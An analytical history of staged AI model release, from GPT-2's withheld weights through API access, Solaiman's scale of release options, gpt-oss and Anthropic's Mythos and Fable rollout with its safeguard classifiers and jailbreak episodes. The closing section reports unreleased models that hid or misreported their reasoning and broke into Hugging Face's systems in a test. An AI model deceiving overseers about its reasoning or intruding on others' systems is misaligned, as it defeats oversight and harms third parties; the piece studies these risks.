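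The argument rested on the team's finding that a detector made from Grover itself worked best against Grover, with 92% accuracy. If this were generally true, withholding a generator would deprive defenders of their best tool. But OpenAI found that a detector made from RoBERTa, a model designed to fill in missing words rather than to write, was better at detecting GPT-2's writing than one made from GPT-2 itself. Defenders could therefore build a good detector from the samples of GPT-2's writing that OpenAI had published in May, without the full model's weights. Researchers still needed the weights to study what the model would write after fine-tuning.

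Zellers and his colleagues also showed how attackers could exploit a public detector. When they discarded the Grover articles that their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect until the researchers retrained the detector on many new examples. A propagandist could filter articles in the same way before posting them.

Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, at first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he released CTRL, he argued that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them, as in information security. OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion from information security.

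### Testing the comparison with software flaws

Ovadya and Whittlestone describe three ways research can help people do harm. It can produce a tool that anyone can use (a product hazard), provide material such as weights or code for people with some skill (a data hazard), or alert people to an idea (an attention hazard). Reducing one hazard can increase another. OpenAI limited the data hazard by withholding weights, but its announcement prompted press coverage that led people on forums to discuss misuse.

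They also describe an "access ratchet," in which a technology becomes steadily easier to obtain and use, and this is very hard to reverse. A lack of misuse so far may only mean that nobody has yet made a convenient tool. For example, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product. Slowing the ratchet could give society time to prepare, even if others eventually copy the research.

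Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it, while defenders' gain depends mainly on whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. The table applies these questions to a software flaw, GPT-2 and research on how to make a dangerous pathogen.

| Question | Software flaw | GPT-2 | Dangerous pathogen |
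|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful | Well-funded groups could; many others could not | Only those with expert biologists |
| Can they use it? | Easily, if they also get working attack code | Easily with the weights; with more difficulty from the paper | Only with laboratory skill and equipment |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually, within weeks | Only partial ones, such as detectors and warier readers | Sometimes, but some viruses resist vaccines |
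| How easily does it spread? | Often by automatic update | Slowly, as websites and readers change their habits | Slowly, as health services vaccinate people |

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have produced it. Who these people are depends on what researchers publish. A paper's original ideas can help strong research groups, code helps weaker programmers, and weights help people who cannot afford the training. OpenAI's choice in February fits this analysis, since the company published the ideas and withheld the part that would save an attacker the most money.

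The case for openness is weakest in its claim to help defenders, because AI often exploits ordinary social habits instead of software. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who telephoned a company using an artificial copy of its chief executive's voice. The fraud relied on people recognising one another by voice, a habit nobody would want to "patch". Software might detect the fake, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. Warning the public about generated text may also make people stop believing true information.

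In computer security, publishing a weakness normally leads to an easy repair, but the practice has caused trouble outside computing before. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock. He saw no simple, fully effective remedy short of replacing the master-key system, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

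Defenders may also learn less than attackers from an AI publication. Large platforms such as Facebook handle much of the misuse, and they employ AI researchers who could probably have made the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their analysis leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of openness, which may outweigh the harm, so they do not conclude that researchers should keep such work secret.

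The comparison also helps explain why GPT-2's release had no clear end point. In responsible disclosure, the delay gives a specific company time to write a patch. Nobody had a similar duty to prepare for GPT-2, and there was no single fix after which it would clearly be safe to stop waiting.

Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher deciding whether to publish should consider the chance that attackers will make the discovery themselves, but not the chance that another researcher will publish it. If every lab reasons that someone else will publish anyway, all of them will publish, even when they would all prefer to wait. Shevlane and Dafoe think the researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Shlegeris had persuaded Leahy with much the same argument. Zellers's team took the other view in September, citing the models already available as a reason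 to release the largest Grover.

Their rule is good for setting a field's norms, but a lab cannot use it to work out how much time its own restraint will gain. A lab that waits alone bears all the disadvantages of waiting, and the public may get little protection in return. The rule therefore works best when labs can find out each other's plans.

### Five years later

Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, reviewed the decision in *Import AI 375* (2024), an issue of his newsletter. He wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly much later, with far better models, and with less serious effects than he had expected. OpenAI had not predicted the use he considered probably the most disruptive, churning out low-quality text to make money online.

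Clark thought that OpenAI had erred by imagining what an evil version of itself would do with GPT-2. Few organisations have as much skill as OpenAI, and misuse grew mainly once simple tools such as ChatGPT let anyone use a model. This fits the access ratchet well. It also suggests that publishing the weights in 2019 would have helped fewer attackers than OpenAI feared, because most people could not have done much with them. Clark also regretted that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its warnings, including none on impersonation.

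Clark suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led people to build more copies, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's account and the project at Brown support this. But Google and Nvidia were also promoting their chips, and several companies followed OpenAI's example by holding models back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later used similar reasoning to argue for openness. In an October 2022 email to the board, which Willison (2026) quoted after it emerged in a lawsuit, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3, writing that this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models". If Clark and Altman are right, a lab's decision affects how soon its rivals release something similar.

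Clark's last argument was that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. He cited an estimate that GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and calculated that by 2024 it would cost about $250. Willison put the 2024 price of training a "GPT-2 class" model at around $20, without specifying its size. Clark's argument is strong against withholding a model permanently, but weaker against OpenAI's attempt to gain some months, because the price had hardly begun to fall in that time.

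## From releasing larger models in steps to widening access in steps, 2020 to 2026

In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API rather than releasing larger versions for download in steps, as it had with GPT-2. The API let other people's software send text to a model on OpenAI's servers and get a continuation back, while OpenAI kept the weights. OpenAI (2020) explained that misuse of GPT-2 was hard to prevent once people could download it, whereas with an API it could choose its customers and cut off any who did harm. The company thought it was "inherently safer" to start with an API and broaden access over time.

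OpenAI first opened its GPT-3 API to a private test group that included Reddit, the study-aid company Quizlet and the Middlebury Institute. Before a customer's product could go live, OpenAI asked who would use it, how open-ended it was and how the customer would deal with misuse. It was wariest of products that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject. It promised to end access for spam, harassment and fake grassroots campaigns. In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list but kept reviewing applications and monitoring use.

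OpenAI had searched forums for hints of how people were using GPT-2, but an API let it observe use directly. After nearly two years, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. This is a strong argument for widening access in steps, because a developer can learn from early users and still change the terms for everyone.

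The API also suited OpenAI's business. The company listed revenue first among its three reasons for choosing it, and added that few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves. Outside researchers now needed OpenAI's permission to study its models. Tens of thousands applied to its academic programme, which began with very few places and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had raised concerns about this kind of concentrated power in 2018.

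Efforts to agree on rules for the whole field moved more slowly. In May 2021 the Partnership on AI published six voluntary recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. The report advised researchers to disclose more in their papers and to make discussion of harmful consequences normal. It advised heads of laboratories to consider those consequences early in a project and to commend staff who spotted them. It also advised conferences and journals to make the consequences part of peer review and to set up a separate review for risky papers. The recommendations dealt mainly with papers, while the harder decisions increasingly concerned models.

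### Solaiman's scale of release options

Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later moved to Hugging Face and wrote *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) there. The paper arranges the ways of releasing a generative AI system on a six-level scale, using systems announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
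| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or app for entering prompts and seeing results | Midjourney, an image generator |
| API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
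| Fully open | Every component, including the training data | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, a developer can also restrict access to chosen people, which Solaiman calls gating. Gating works better when the model stays on the developer's servers, because anyone who downloads the weights can pass them on.

The developer must also decide which parts of a system to release, and Solaiman sorts these into three overlapping groups. The first is the model itself, meaning the weights and the ability to query or adapt them. The second is material for analysing risks, such as information about the training data and the results of safety tests. The third is material for replicating the system, such as training code, settings and a technical paper. Connor Leahy, for example, had relied on OpenAI's published code to train his copy of GPT-2.

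The main tension in Solaiman's account is between avoiding concentrated power and limiting misuse. At the closed end, a few rich companies decide how a system behaves and who benefits from it, and few outsiders can check whether it treats some groups worse than others. At the open end, anyone can audit the system, but nobody can track what people do with it, and users can remove its safety filters. Solaiman wants developers at every level of access to add protections, such as documentation and limits on use, and to bring in people from outside computer science, but she does not recommend one level for all systems.

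She also found that developers had become less open since GPT-2's staged release. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end of the scale, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind most often kept systems fully closed, while OpenAI most often allowed restricted access. The most open systems came mainly from smaller groups founded on a commitment to openness. GPT-2's release may not have caused the change, since models were also becoming more expensive to build and easier to sell, which gave companies other reasons to keep them closed.

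### Staged release as movement along the scale

Staged release fits awkwardly among Solaiman's levels because it describes how access changes over time, while the other five describe what people can do with a system at a given moment. Stability AI, for example, began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by letting people use it on a server, and planned to publish the weights later. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 moved from hosted access to an API after seven months. Both moved between other levels on the scale. GPT-2's release was different because the public could download the model at each stage, and the stages differed in model size.

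Solaiman classes each system by its original method of release, and notes that GPT-2 would now count as downloadable. This is enough for charting trends, but it doesn't show how long a restriction lasted. Her definition of staged release also requires a "predetermined amount of time", and OpenAI published no schedule for GPT-2. It is more useful to treat staged release as a series of steps, and to ask what changes at each step and what has to happen before the next one.

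Someone leaked Stable Diffusion's weights 12 days after the hosted release began, so Stability AI did not get to choose when to take its next step. The leak left little time for substantial research on the system's social effects, which Solaiman estimates takes at least weeks and sometimes years. A developer who keeps a model on a server therefore has to guard against theft as well as replication.

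In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) revised the scale in another way, separating availability, which the 2023 scale measures, from access, meaning whether people can use what a developer makes available. Access depends on resources (such as hardware and money), usability (including the skill a system requires) and utility (such as whether a model works well in the user's language).

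Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally took at least eight specialised processors, costing about $200,000. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights to itself, yet customers could use the model for $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $30 per million of output. A closed model can thus reach far more people than an open one, including people who mean harm and have no technical skill. This agrees with Jack Clark's observation about ChatGPT and misuse. A price cut or a simpler interface can therefore widen access as much as a new release can.

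### OpenAI's return to open weights

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. It released both sizes on the same day, after Sam Altman had postponed the release in June and again in July. In July he said that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were published.

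*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tested how dangerous the larger model could become. They fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at hacking and at biology tasks relevant to weapons. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It was at most slightly better at biology than open models from other developers.

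This gave outsiders a clearer standard than OpenAI had offered for GPT-2. But the comparison with other open models faces the same objection as GPT-2's last step, since slight increases can add up. The tests also measured what OpenAI's staff could achieve in 2025, while others can keep altering the weights with better methods for as long as copies exist.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic applied staged release to computer security, the field the original analogy came from. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic would not offer the model to the public. Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to secure their software before attackers had anything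 similar. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and committed up to $100 million in free use.

The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model had also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers had fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

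The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Experts, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as severe as the model had estimated.

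Project Glasswing was much closer to responsible disclosure than GPT-2's release had been, because defenders could repair specific flaws during the delay. The partners had flaws to fix in their own products, and Anthropic privately reported flaws in open-source software under its usual 90-day deadline. A patch could remove each flaw completely, which favours defenders by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria.

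Patching was nevertheless slow, and a delay helps only to the extent that maintainers have time to fix the software. Of the 530 severe open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75. Most of the 90 days still remained, and some fixes had probably gone uncounted, but Anthropic acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Severe flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

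### From Mythos to Fable

Anthropic released a similar model to the public before the repairs were finished. It had made release conditional on first developing safeguards against misuse, and in May it wrote that no company had strong enough ones. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more member organisations. A week later Anthropic released that model, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months had passed since the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

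Fable 5 runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or when someone seems to be collecting answers to train a competing model. Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity restrictions.

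Unlike GPT-2's early public users, who got smaller versions of the model, Fable's users got the full model with some of its abilities blocked, so the protection depended on how well the blocking worked. Testers outside Anthropic spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful tasks, and found none. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks entirely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

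On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, was sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute that evening. The model replied at 6.57 pm Pacific time but was unavailable at 6.59.

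Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputed the danger. In Anthropic's tests, much weaker models could find the same flaws, and even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

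The suspension confirmed that hosted access can be reversed, unlike the release of GPT-2's weights, but it also cut off every legitimate user, including the defenders who relied on Mythos 5. Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a suspension. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, which adds a stage before public release.

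In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work. On 9 November it extended the split to its next models, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has safeguards, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged biology questions now go to Opus 5, a newer model than the one that handles flagged cybersecurity questions.

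This standing application process resembles that of the genetic database dbGaP, except that a company decides who qualifies. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues warn that a developer who selects people by field of expertise may miss useful contributions that nobody foresaw.

### Whether Mythos was hype

Critics had accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2, and some said the same of Anthropic. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted one who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. The critic also asked how much people had helped the model find the flaws. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Anthropic's model on several cybersecurity tests, and that the launch of GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe.

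Some outsiders could evaluate the model. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed all the public evidence it could find. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index, which mostly measures the ability to exploit flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (likely range three to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some comparisons that rated the two models equal had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

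The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded severe flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

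Defenders mainly need to find flaws, which cheaper models could already do well. Attackers also need to exploit them, and Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at exploitation. It was therefore reasonable for Anthropic to restrict that ability temporarily, even if its publicity about the number of flaws found made the model look more exceptional than it was.

Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Daybreak initiative alongside Glasswing as a source of money for finding flaws, and Epoch's test results include a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-cyber. In November Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with GPT-6 Cyber, a successor to GPT-5.5-cyber. More than one company now has separate models for security work, and a restriction by either company gains less time when the other is close behind.

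### Models that may never be released

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' next models would reach the public. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, reported that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The models had been difficult to control in internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

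One option under discussion was to keep the strongest models for internal use and sell products made using them. This would return those models to the fully closed end of Solaiman's scale, where power is most concentrated. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage.

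Developers can no longer assume that a model is harmless until it is released, as GPT-2 was. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's computer systems during a test.
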